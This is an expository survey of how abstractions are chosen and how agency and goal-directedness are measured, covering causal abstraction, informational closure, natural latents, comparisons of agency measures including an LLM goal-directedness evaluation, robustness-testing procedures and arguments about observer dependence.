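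The constructive version of strong abstraction is expected to be the most useful in practice, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats it as central. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, so the choice between the two definitions can change which descriptions qualify as abstractions.

Under the constructive version, if the detailed variables for the corridor mouse are the cheese's location and whether the mouse moves left or right, a modeller can't keep the location and replace the move with "towards or away". That new variable depends on both the location and the move, so the clusters would overlap. But if the modeller starts with the location and "towards or away", then "left or right" fails for the same reason. The test compares a coarse description with a detailed one, so the modeller can't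 use it to choose which detailed description to start from.

In practice, a coarse model rarely matches a detailed one exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) measures how far the coarse model is from being an exact abstraction of the detailed one. In the example of the two diets, a coarse model that predicted a risk of 70 for a total of 190 would be wrong by 20 for both. The modeller must decide how to measure such errors and how large an error to accept.

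### Descriptions that predict themselves

A modeller can also ask whether a coarse description predicts its own future as well as the details would. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, apply this idea to large-scale physical states, such as that of a gas at a given temperature and pressure. They start with the variables an observer can measure and wants to predict, then group together all past records that give the same probabilities for future measurements. These groups, called causal states, form the coarsest description that predicts those measurements as well as possible.

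For example, suppose the mouse that runs through three rooms, with a camera in the third, stops at random in one of four corners of each room, so there are 12 detailed states. The time since the last sighting is enough to predict the next one, which gives three causal states, one for each room. The corners don't affect the causal state because they don't help predict sightings. If the observer recorded only the corner, past corners would not help predict future ones, and there would be a single causal state.

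This procedure selects one description once the observer has chosen what to measure. Shalizi and Moore regard the choice of measurements as subjective, but they regard the resulting states as objective because the system's dynamics determine those states. The dynamics don't make one choice of measurements better than another. In their view, descriptions of a fluid at several levels can coexist because they are used to answer different questions.

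They also compare levels by how much of the information in a state helps to predict the future. For a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature, pressure and number of atoms, specifying the total energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 (87%) help to predict the energy a millisecond later. For the exact state of all the atoms, about 50% of the information helps to predict the state a nanosecond later. They acknowledge that the two time steps differ, but the energy's advantage is even larger if both levels use the same one.

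Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, study when a coarse process runs independently of its details, as a computer program does not depend on the exact state of each transistor. If X is the detailed process and Z the coarse one, Z is informationally closed when

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

for any length of future. They prove that this is equivalent to a form of causal closure, in which every detailed difference that affects Z's future is visible in Z itself. Its causal interpretation holds only if X includes everything relevant.

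One of their examples is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, the model picks a molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. Suppose q is ½ and three of the four molecules are on the left. The number on the left falls to two with probability ¾ × ½ = 3/8, rises to four with probability ¼ × ½ = 1/8, and otherwise stays the same. These probabilities are the same whichever three molecules are on the left, so the five possible counts can replace the 16 detailed states.

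### How many descriptions are closed?

The building with three connected rooms and a sealed one has 15 possible groupings of its rooms, few enough to check by hand. A simple test for closure requires every room in a group to give the same probabilities for the next group, so that the present group is enough without any memory. Six groupings pass:

- The modeller can keep all four rooms separate.
- The modeller can merge any two of the three connected rooms, which can be done in three ways.
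- The modeller can merge all three connected rooms.
- The modeller can merge everything.

The other nine fail because they group the sealed room with one or two connected rooms. If the experiments put the mouse in a room and record where it goes next, the same six satisfy causal consistency.

The definition that Rosas and colleagues use allows an unlimited memory of the past, which makes all 15 groupings closed, including the nine that were excluded before. Suppose the modeller merges the sealed room with one connected room. A mouse in the connected part will eventually appear in another room, but a mouse in the sealed room never will, so a long enough record shows where the mouse is. Nothing else about its past helps to predict its future.

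Rosas and colleagues recognise that closure alone can admit too many levels. A variable that is pure noise is closed, because neither its own past nor the finer details can predict it. They therefore treat descriptions as equivalent if they have the same causal states. In the building, 14 of the groupings have two causal states, "connected" and "sealed", and the grouping that merges everything has only one, so the 15 descriptions reduce to two, one of which is trivial.

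Other systems have several nontrivial closed levels. Rosas and colleagues describe a random walk on a network whose points form communities. A modeller can track the walker's current point, its community or only the size of that community, and both of the coarser levels are closed. Rosas and colleagues arrange all of a system's closed levels in a hierarchy and don't pick a single best one.

A description that few people would think of using can also satisfy closure. In one cellular automaton, the cells form a ring and each is either 0 or 1. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1, and otherwise becomes 0. Whether the total number of 1s is odd or even never changes, because each cell contributes to three new values. For example, 10000 becomes 11001. Knowing whether the total is odd or even now is therefore enough to predict whether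 it will be odd or even at any later step, but it gives almost no information about the pattern.

### Natural latents

A good description might also be one that other modellers can understand. This idea underlies the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, the hypothesis is that short summaries contain most of what matters about a system to things far away from it, and that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries.

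Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one modeller's summary can be calculated from another's. They consider two modellers, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and give them the same probabilities. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, which is a quantity they don't observe directly. Alice's latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

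- Mediation: once we know the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: we can work out the latent from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

Bob's latent only has to meet the mediation condition. The theorem is that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of any such latent Bob might have if and only if hers is natural.

Suppose Alice's latent is the temperature, and each part contains enough readings to determine it exactly. Once we know Bob's latent, the two parts are independent, so the temperature worked out from X₁ is independent of the one worked out from X₂. But these are always the same temperature, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. So Bob's latent must determine the temperature.

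The converse holds because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. This meets the mediation condition, since once we know X₁, X₂ can tell us nothing more about it. He could also use X₂. Alice can cover both cases only if her latent is a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

If Alice and Bob both have natural latents for the same parts, each latent is a function of the other. The criterion therefore selects at most one summary, apart from how its values are labelled, and it may select none. For example, two thermometers that are each right 80% of the time, independently, agree only 68% of the time. Only a constant can be worked out with certainty from each reading on its own, and a constant doesn't explain why the readings usually agree.

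### Many readings of one temperature

The theorem also has an approximate version that covers imperfect thermometers. Suppose the weather is warm or cold with equal probability, each reading is right 80% of the time, and Alice divides the readings into two equal batches. The temperature meets the mediation condition exactly, because errors in one batch are independent of errors in the other. It comes closer to meeting the redundancy condition as the batches grow. If one batch leaves ε bits of uncertainty about the temperature, the theorem guarantees that Bob's latent leaves at most 2ε bits.

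| Readings in each batch | Uncertainty left by one batch | Most that Bob's latent can leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 bits | 1.44 bits |
| 3 | 0.41 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 9 | 0.08 bits | 0.17 bits |
| 27 | 0.001 bits | 0.002 bits |

Without any readings, the uncertainty is 1 bit, so the guarantee is useless for single readings and nearly perfect for batches of 27. The result therefore depends on how Alice divides the data. If she treats 54 readings as separate parts, each leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, but the temperature is very close to a natural latent when she groups them into two batches. Wentworth and Lorell likewise recommend grouping many observations into a few large parts.

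They work through one numerical example, using a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch of flips leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. By the theorem, the coin's bias therefore determines that result to within about 0.12 bits. This confirms that the limits can be tight for a distribution they chose, but it doesn't test whether people or machines use natural latents.

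### What Alice and Bob must already share

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the observed variables, on how to divide them into parts and on their probabilities. Suppose two perfect thermometers always agree, both reading "warm" or both reading "cold". If Alice treats the two readings as the two parts, the temperature is a natural latent. Bob might instead record the first reading and whether the second agrees with it. He has the same information, but his second variable never changes, so it is independent of the first and he needs no latent to explain a connection between them. The temperature isn't natural for his variables because knowing that the readings agree doesn't reveal whether it is warm or cold.

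This is the same difficulty that Spirtes found with the positions of two particles and the gap between them. The natural latents theorem can show that modellers with the same variables should share a summary, but not that they should share variables. Wentworth and Lorell state the assumption that variables are shared and call it crucial. It is more plausible when the parts are separate places or times, as they usually imagine, than when they are arbitrary combinations of measurements.

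In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Chan, Lang and Jenner criticised the wider research programme before this theorem appeared. They argued that several of its main claims lacked theoretical support, that its results didn't address how a mind represents an abstraction, and that its theoretical approach might not be a good way to find out whether different minds share abstractions. Wentworth largely agreed that the support was missing. He also withdrew the suggestion that an exact constraint between parts of a system generally implies a short summary.

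The 2025 paper answers some of the criticism about missing theory. It states exact conditions for guaranteed translation, proves that they are necessary and sufficient, and allows for errors. It doesn't settle how minds represent their summaries. Alice's latent may be a function of Bob's, but the function could be extremely hard to compute, for example if Bob stored his summary in encrypted form. Wentworth and Lorell say people would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. They expect systems with limited capacity to use natural latents, but present this as intuition, not a theorem. As evidence that concepts converge, they point out that children learn words from a handful of examples and that different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations.

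### The same criteria in two buildings

The sealed-room building has an exact natural latent between the mouse's present room and its next one. We can tell from either room whether the mouse is in the connected part, and once we know that, the present room gives no further information about the next. The result does not hold exactly for the rooms with a trap, because a mouse in room A is safe for one step while a mouse in room B has a 20% risk of being caught.

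| Criterion | Sealed-room building | Rooms A and B with a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Highest effective information | Merge the three connected rooms | Merge A and B |
| Causal consistency, or closure without memory | 6 of 15 groupings pass | Only full detail and merging everything pass |
| Natural latent between one step and the next | "Connected or sealed" | None |

The criteria agree when a building divides cleanly but otherwise give little guidance. In the first building, the natural latent selects the grouping with the most effective information, which is also among the six that pass. In the second, causal consistency rejects the grouping with the most effective information because "outside the trap" covers two different risks. The second building also has no natural latent, since the mouse can move from B into the trap and neither room alone shows which side of that move the other is on.

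### Do these criteria find agents?

None of these criteria involves goals, so a description can meet them without containing an agent. For example, the number of gas molecules on the left tends to return to half the total, much as a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature. Closure means that we can predict this number without tracking each molecule, but it does not show that the gas is trying to balance itself.

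A closed description can leave out agents that the detailed one contains. Rosas and colleagues discuss simulations of refugees moving between camps. Under certain conditions, a modeller can predict how many people will be in each place from the current counts alone, without simulating individuals. The counts are a good description for planning supplies, but they include no variable for where any one person is trying to go.

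The criteria also leave some differences in agency scores unresolved. Suppose the corridor mouse can go right by three routes that all lead to the same place. Recording two moves is then causally consistent with recording four, but the cheese-seeker's MEG depends on which description the modeller uses. A modeller could require the coarsest description that predicts whether the mouse gets the cheese, which is the one with two moves. But that description would give the wrong baseline if the three routes were separate tunnels.

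Wentworth hopes natural abstractions will help explain agency. He discusses a research plan for this in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), using examples such as financial markets and bacteria that find sugar. A natural latent can pick out a pattern in behaviour. Suppose a mouse either always goes to the cheese or always avoids it, and Alice divides the record of its trials into two batches. Either batch reveals which kind of mouse it is, and once she knows that, the batches are independent. Whether the mouse goes to the cheese or avoids it is therefore a natural latent.

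The same reasoning applies to a mouse that always turns left or always turns right, so a natural latent can be a habit as easily as a goal. The reasoning also doesn't show why the first mouse goes to the cheese. Bob might explain the record by what the mouse wants and how it chooses its actions. Alice can work out the mouse's behaviour from his explanation, but not the reverse, because opposite goals can produce the same behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed.

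## Do different measures agree, and how can a result be tested for robustness?

If several measures of agency track the same property, they should rank systems in roughly the same order. Researchers have rarely checked this by computing more than one measure on the same systems.

### Automata that solve the same task

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) is one of the broadest comparisons. It used simulated agents controlled by small networks of on/off units, with up to four hidden units between the sensors and the motors. Each agent had to follow a path on which symbols showed where to turn left or right. In the easiest version of the task, the symbols always had the same meaning. In the other two, either two or four symbols changed meaning between trials, so it helped to remember their meanings.

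Albantakis simulated evolution 50 times for each of the three versions and took one agent from each final generation. Of these 150, 97 completed every training path: 50 in the easiest version, 31 in the version with two changing symbols and 16 in the version with four. All 97 also completed two new paths. They performed similarly but were wired differently. In some agents the hidden units influenced one another in loops, while in others signals travelled only one way.

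Several of the measures Albantakis compared appeared above. Predictive information is what Krakauer and colleagues call organismal individuality. A₄ is close to their colonial individuality. It measures how much knowing the agent's past state helps predict its present state when its last four sensor readings are already known. Albantakis calculated A₄ first from the agents' recorded activity and then from interventions that put the network in every possible state. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

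| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Effective information and A₄ from interventions | 0.93 |
| Predictive information and A₄ from recordings | 0.85 |
| Effective information and predictive information | 0.78 |
| A₄ from recordings and A₄ from interventions | 0.70 |

The highest correlation is partly built in, because effective information in these networks equals the interventional measure with one past sensor reading instead of four. The 0.85 correlation between A₄ from recordings and predictive information must come mostly from differences between tasks, because A₄ was near 0 bits for agents in the easiest version and about 1 bit for agents in the other two, with little variation within each version. Two measures can both show that harder tasks produce more autonomous agents, yet rank two agents on the same task differently.

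Other measures did not agree. The hidden units' share in causing an agent's movements varied widely within each version and didn't correlate with any other measure of autonomy. Φ had no clear correlation with measures of how closed off the agent's state is from information in its surroundings. Albantakis got opposite rankings of the three versions by the complexity of the agents' activity, depending on whether the complexity was measured from the recordings or by disturbing the networks and watching them settle.

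Measures based on recordings and measures based on interventions can disagree about the same system. Suppose a memory unit stores the direction of the last turn, and every turn on the route is to the left. A recording of what the unit did on this route always shows "left", so its predictive information is 0. If an experimenter sets the unit to "left" and "right" equally often, it keeps each value until the next turn, so its effective information is 1 bit. Effective information is higher because it measures what the unit can do, including storing a value that never occurred on this route.

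Albantakis sees little reason to prefer recordings when the researcher knows the whole network, and concludes that two systems that behave equivalently may differ widely in autonomy. A follower of Dennett would reply that the intentional stance predicts the behaviour of both equally well. Her data can't show which view is right, because there was no independent standard for which agents were more autonomous.

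The units in Albantakis's comparison were also either on or off, so nobody had to choose how finely to measure them. Martius and Olbrich (2015), in *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots*, point out that predictive information depends on the resolution of the measurements when a system has continuous states. In deterministic systems, it grows without limit as the resolution increases. They propose separating the part that depends on resolution from the part that doesn't, which would be a sensible first step before repeating Albantakis's comparison on real robots.

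### Scoring a system against its own capabilities

A system may miss its goal because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations by comparing a model's performance with what its measured capabilities would allow:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

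A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its capabilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using four tasks with simulated blocks:

- Information Gathering: measure blocks with a noisy instrument, as often as desired, and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- Cognitive Effort: divide blocks of known heights into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible.
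- Plan and Execute: solve the same problem and build the towers, despite random disturbances and distracting text.
- Combined: do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

The capability estimate comes from smaller tasks. For Information Gathering, the model estimates the height of a single block, and the researchers record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The simulated builder's average tower height is the "full use" term in the formula.

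Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm tall. A random pair averages 16 cm, and the best pair reaches 18 cm. Given its measurement errors, model A could average 17.8 cm, but its towers average 17.2 cm, so it scores (17.2 − 16)/(17.8 − 16) = 0.67. Model B measures less accurately and could average only 17.1 cm, but if it does, it scores 1. Model B is then more goal-directed by this measure, even though model A builds taller towers.

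Most of the real models scored below 1 on at least some tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their capabilities. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. To check whether longer conversations explained the drop, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally performed better this way than on the full task, so length wasn't the whole explanation.

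The models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. They compared the orders without calculating a correlation coefficient. They also tried two other measures. The first, how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, matched the main scores except for the Gemini models, which were three of the eight. The second was the number of measurements a model took when its only task was to estimate a height. The median number matched the main scores except for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the mean showed much less of a trend. They had a reason to use the median, since weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement, but the agreement depends on that choice.

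The score also depends on the models trying hard in the small tasks. If model A had measured carelessly there too, the simulation might have predicted an average of only 17.2 cm, which would have raised the model's score from 0.67 to 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones. They think this is plausible and supported by the drop they found, but acknowledge that a larger task might motivate a model more.

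Adjusting for capability gives no score for a stone that "wants" cheese, though Rajcic and Søgaard suggest it could help with such odd cases. The stone's actual, random and best possible performance are all the same, so the formula gives 0/0.

### Classifiers that look for sparse rewards

Xu and Rivera's ratio is hard to calculate in large environments, so they estimate it with a classifier. They generate policies in two ways, train the classifier to identify which way produced a given policy, and convert its probability p into a score of p/(1 − p). In one version, half the policies come from sparse rewards and half from dense rewards, which give a value to every state. A policy then counts as more goal-directed the more it looks like it came from a sparse reward.

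They expect sparse rewards to favour policies that look far ahead. But potential shaping can spread a reward for reaching the cheese over every step towards it without changing the best policy. A sparse reward and a dense one can therefore lead the mouse to behave in the same way, and the score depends on how often each kind of reward produces that behaviour in the modeller's sample.

In Xu and Rivera's tests with Taxi, a simple game about collecting and delivering a passenger, the ratings depended heavily on the settings. When they changed the sparsity setting, the ratings of all the test policies moved much closer to "sparse". In another test, they altered 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the ratings stayed about the same. They count the second result as evidence against their classifiers, although they also question the definition of incoherence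 behind the test.

They also fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama 2 on maths problems, calculating the training error from one random token (a piece of text), ten tokens or every token. A classifier trained on the copies' internal activations ranked them correctly by sparsity, even when the copies had trained on a different set of problems. Sparse training therefore leaves a detectable trace, but the experiment doesn't show that the trace is a goal.

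### Where the definitions themselves conflict

We can use the corridor to compare three of these measures by hand. Suppose every mouse can reach the cheese on every trial, and rewards depend only on whether it does.

| Mouse | MEG | Capability-adjusted score | Xu and Rivera's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 1 | 2 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | −1 | 2 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

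The measures agree about the first and third mice, but only the capability-adjusted score distinguishes seeking cheese from avoiding it. The measures also account for ability differently. A mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time has a MEG of 0.19 if the model includes its eyes as part of the mouse. Its capability-adjusted score is 0.6 if it could have succeeded every time, and 1 if 80% was the best its eyesight allowed.

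Two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose two of four doors lead to cheese. One mouse always uses the same cheese door, and another picks at random between the two. If the candidate goals include preferences among doors, the first mouse has a MEG of 1.39 and the second 0.69. But *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* suggests that agents with more varied behaviour could be said to have more agency, if the variety comes from internal drives.

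Measures of agency can disagree because they measure different parts of it. Recent work increasingly separates these parts. *A Matter of Time* (2026) treats autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and open-endedness as separate thresholds, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) divides goal-directed behaviour into five components, including resilience and adaptation.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) rates six AI systems on seven dimensions, once in use and once idle. ChatGPT ranks last in use, with an average of 1.57, but third when idle, with 0.86. The other five keep the same order, apart from a tie. ChatGPT ranks below Apple's Siri in use only because of one dimension, the ability to act on the environment. Without it, both average 1.5. These ratings are weak evidence about the systems themselves, because five are provisional and based on documentation, and the top-scoring system's own developer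 rated it.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have applied MEG, Orseau and colleagues' method, and Kenton and colleagues' test to the same set of systems.

### Ranges of priors and sets of choices

A researcher who has settled on one measure can still test how much its result depends on their other choices. To test the effect of the prior, they can use robust Bayesian analysis, which involves specifying a set of reasonable priors and reporting the range of results. For the straight path to the magenta balloon, with its lead of 6.85 nats, prior probabilities of agency from 1% to 50% give final probabilities from about 90% to 99.9%.

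That range comes from varying only the split between agents and devices. For the ten-move corridor, we can also vary the number of goals from 4 to 20 and use either the wide or the narrow prior for the error rate. If only the magenta goal fits, the path is between 1.3 and 45 times as probable under the agent mixture. With prior probabilities of agency from 10% to 50%, the final probability of agency ranges from 13% to 98%. Someone who considers all these priors reasonable therefore can't settle the question from ten moves.

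Multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, extends the idea beyond priors. The researcher lists the defensible options at every step of a study and repeats the analysis with every combination. An agency experiment with six choices and three options for each would need 3⁶ = 729 calculations per system, although some combinations may make no sense.

The proportion of combinations that favour agency is not the probability of agency, because adding near-copies of one option would change the proportion without adding evidence. Researchers should also separate choices that leave the question unchanged, such as the number of useless goals, from choices that change it. Changing the target from cheese to final position tests for a different goal, so they should report those results separately.

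### A procedure for a small experiment

These methods suggest the following procedure:

1. Before collecting data, write down the boundary, variables, actions, candidate goals, priors and model of mistakes, along with the acceptable alternatives and the score needed for each verdict.
2. Include controls: at least one system built to pursue a goal and one built to follow a reaction rule.
3. Change one choice at a time and recalculate every score, including those of the controls.
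4. Change the choices together, in every combination that makes sense.
5. Report all the results and the smallest change that reverses the verdict.

The controls must suit the definition. A program that plans routes but never learns is a good example of an agent for Orseau and colleagues' method, but a poor one for Kenton and colleagues' test.

The researcher can also vary the environment. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using a language model that moved through grids towards a goal square. They reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes affects the task's difficulty, and they found no statistically significant differences in performance. But when they added a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of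 its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another test, they used grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a key, and ran the same grids without the key for comparison. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Without the tests with keys, a researcher might conclude that only the goal square influenced the model's route.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a robot is heading for its charger or just reacting to walls. One control plans the shortest route to the charger, and the other turns left at every wall. The invented scores below show the agents' lead over the devices in nats, so a positive score means "agent".

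| Goals | Devices' memory | Route planner | Wall follower | Test robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 places | 1 move | 9.0 | −12.0 | 4.0 |
| 40 places | 1 move | 6.7 | −14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 places | 2 moves | 10.0 | −10.0 | 1.0 |
| 40 places | 2 moves | 7.7 | −12.3 | −1.3 |
| 4 places and "turn left at walls" | 1 move | 8.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 40 places and "turn left at walls" | 1 move | 6.7 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
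| 4 places and "turn left at walls" | 2 moves | 9.8 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| 40 places and "turn left at walls" | 2 moves | 7.7 | 2.9 | −1.3 |

The last four rows fail the control test because they classify the wall follower as an agent. Once "turn left at walls" counts as a goal, the wall follower counts as pursuing a goal just by following its programmed rule. The researcher can exclude these rows if they said in advance that they would reject any setting that misclassified a control.

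In the other four rows, neither change reverses the verdict on its own, but the two together do. A researcher who varied only one choice at a time would wrongly conclude that the verdict was robust. Cancelling the robot's lead takes about 218 useless goals when the devices have a one-move memory, but only 11 when they have a two-move memory.

The researcher can then vary the prior probability of agency. With priors from 20% to 80%, the first row gives a final probability of 93% to 99.5%, and the first four rows together give a range of 6% to 99.5%. The researcher should report that the robot looks like an agent in the original analysis, but that the verdict reverses if the list of goals is longer and the devices have more memory. This also suggests further tests, such as putting the robot in a maze where heading for the charger and reacting to walls would lead to different routes.

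The procedure covers only the alternatives the researcher thought of. If Orseau and colleagues had included only balloons as candidate goals, they could have tried hundreds of combinations of priors and error rates without testing whether the triangle that turned at walls was avoiding the walls. A colleague who expects the opposite result may be able to suggest missing alternatives before the experiment begins, but nobody can show that the list is complete.

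## Does dependence on the observer undermine the measures?

Robustness tests show how much a verdict depends on a researcher's choices, but they can't eliminate that dependence. Abel and colleagues argue that every verdict depends on some such choices. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

### The argument from four conditions

Abel and colleagues take their definition of agency largely from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009). Under this definition, a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that checking each of these four conditions requires first making a choice, so checking for agency requires making all four choices.

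| Condition | Choice it requires | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | What counts as inside the system | Jiang's proof that some quantities change with the boundary |
| Source of action | Which causal variables to include | Kenton and colleagues' statement that their results depend on the variables |
| Goal | What counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal | A theorem that zero reward fits every behaviour, plus examples |
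| Adaptivity | Which changes in behaviour count | An earlier theorem by Abel and others about policies |

The support is uneven. For the source of action, Abel and colleagues contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. They claim that in some cases one plausible set of variables shows that there is an agent and another shows that there isn't. Kenton and colleagues' procedure does find no agent on the icy grid if the modeller leaves out both the mouse's position and the cheese. But that model can't be used to detect what the mouse cares about, so the result doesn't refute the claim that the mouse is an agent.

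The paper gives the example of a rock, which could have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. The theorem about zero reward shows that behaviour alone doesn't determine a goal, but not that every principle for excluding silly goals is arbitrary. To support the claim that they are all arbitrary, the paper lists several principles that researchers have used, such as simplicity and usefulness for prediction, but doesn't prove that none is better than the others.

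The adaptivity claim rests on a theorem, but the disagreement it describes is partly about what "adapt" means. A corridor mouse that always goes to the cheese changes its move when the cheese changes sides, but never changes its rule. Anyone who knows this policy can agree that the mouse adapts if a change of move counts, but not if only a change of rule counts. Abel and colleagues quote a similar remark by Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, and that what matters is what it is adaptive to.

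A measurement that requires a frame can still give the same result in different frames. If a stone's output never changes, the stone isn't adaptive under any standard that requires some change of output, so it lacks agency in every frame that uses such a standard. Abel and colleagues leave room for such cases by limiting their claims about goals and adaptivity to "nearly all" or "many" systems.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary. Their argument supports this in the sense that the system doesn't settle the choice, but it doesn't show that no choice is better than another. A researcher can have good reasons to reject total cholesterol as a variable, or to treat a mouse's eyes as part of its environment when studying how it decides. Abel and colleagues want principles for choosing frames, though they say it is unclear which ones are defensible. They suggest that Dennett's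 intentional stance could supply one, by favouring the frame that predicts or explains best. If it did, some frames would be better than others.

"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" describes its argument as purely philosophical and leaves a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. So far, the argument shows that researchers must state their choices.

### In the eye of the beholder?

Under MEG's definition, a mouse in a grid without cheese, where every behaviour scores 0, does not count as cheese-seeking. Only one expected utility is achievable there, and the most random policy that achieves it is a uniform guess, so the model that MacDermott and colleagues use for a cheese-seeking mouse predicts no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard use this grid to argue that MEG is too permissive. Their objection would work against a definition that counted every optimal policy as goal-directed,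 since every policy is optimal when there is no cheese to get.

In another of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They suggest that the result may depend on how the modeller formalises the case, who might, for instance, draw an arrow from the move to the mouse's fate. But the score is 0 with or without that arrow, because both moves have the same expected utility. The arrow would only stop the theorem that rules out goal-directedness without influence from applying, since that theorem requires that the utility depend on nothing downstream of the mouse's decision.

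Questions about the exact content of a goal are harder to answer. Does a mouse that goes for cheese want the whole cheese or just its protein? Would it still go for cheese that it could eat only later? Would legal ownership of the cheese satisfy it? Each added condition defines a different goal.

Experiments can answer some of these questions. Suppose ten features of the cheese might matter to the mouse, and each either does or doesn't, independently of the others. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible goals, and ten experiments that each change one feature can identify the mouse's. However, the list of possible features has no natural end, and some goals lead to the same behaviour in every experiment. The result therefore depends on which alternatives were considered. Similarly, a doctor who tests for ten allergies learns nothing about an eleventh, but the ten results are still objective.

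Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice looking for the same cheese. The mice choose simultaneously and can observe each other's decisions. The causal graph then contains a loop, which the models behind MEG don't allow. Game theory offers ways to handle such cases, but the modeller must assume that the mice either cooperate or compete, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that mutual influence makes goal-directedness computationally intractable.

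If the mice choose at the same moment, neither can see the other's choice before making its own. If they react to each other over several steps, the modeller can remove the loop by using separate variables for each step. MEG also takes the mice's behaviour as given, so the modeller doesn't have to work out what each mouse believes about the other.

For example, suppose each end of the corridor has a piece of cheese, worth 1 to a mouse that gets it alone and 0.5 to a mouse that shares it. Mouse A always goes right. If mouse B goes left 80% of the time, going right is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 to A, and going left is worth 0.6, so A gets the maximum score of 0.69. If B goes left 50% of the time, both ends are worth 0.75 to A, and A scores 0. We can calculate A's score, but it depends on B's behaviour as well as A's.

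In larger games, the amount of calculation required is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't make the answer depend on the observer. For example, the question of whether White can force a win in chess has a definite answer, even though nobody has worked it out.

### Reading a task from a network's weights

Some researchers look for goals inside a system instead of in its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard tested this approach by training up to 1,000 linear neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Each task used data from a different pair of bell-shaped distributions, and a linear boundary could separate the two classes. A second classifier, called a probe, then had to identify each network's task from its raw weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

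Once there were enough networks for a reliable test, neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that weights don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can carry out the same task.

A tiny network shows how a probe can fail for this reason. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. In one task the output must have the same sign as the input, and in the other it must have the opposite sign. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both solve the same-sign task, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both solve the opposite-sign task. No straight line separates these two pairs, so a linear probe can't identify every network's task, but the product ab is positive for one task and negative for the other. Larger networks have many more equivalent sets of weights. For example, we can arrange a layer of eight hidden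 units in 8! = 40,320 orders without changing what the network does.

The weights must contain the information in some form, because they determine how the network classifies every point. If the tasks require different boundaries, a researcher could usually identify a network's task by testing it on points from both tasks. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the result may reflect the limits of the probes, although both kinds of probe failed. Both used raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera had more success with the internal activations of Llama 2.

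These probes couldn't recover the tasks from raw weights. But Rajcic and Søgaard knew which task they had given each network, so the experiment doesn't show that which task a network had depended on the observer.

### Patterns that some observers miss

Rajcic and Søgaard say that a measurement reveals only a relation between a system and the framework used to observe it. Such a relation can still be objective. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends a view of this kind about beliefs, which he compares to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is an abstract point, but physicists have good reason to use it. He contrasts it with the centre of the smallest sphere that could enclose all the socks he has ever lost. That point is just as well defined but probably no use to any science.

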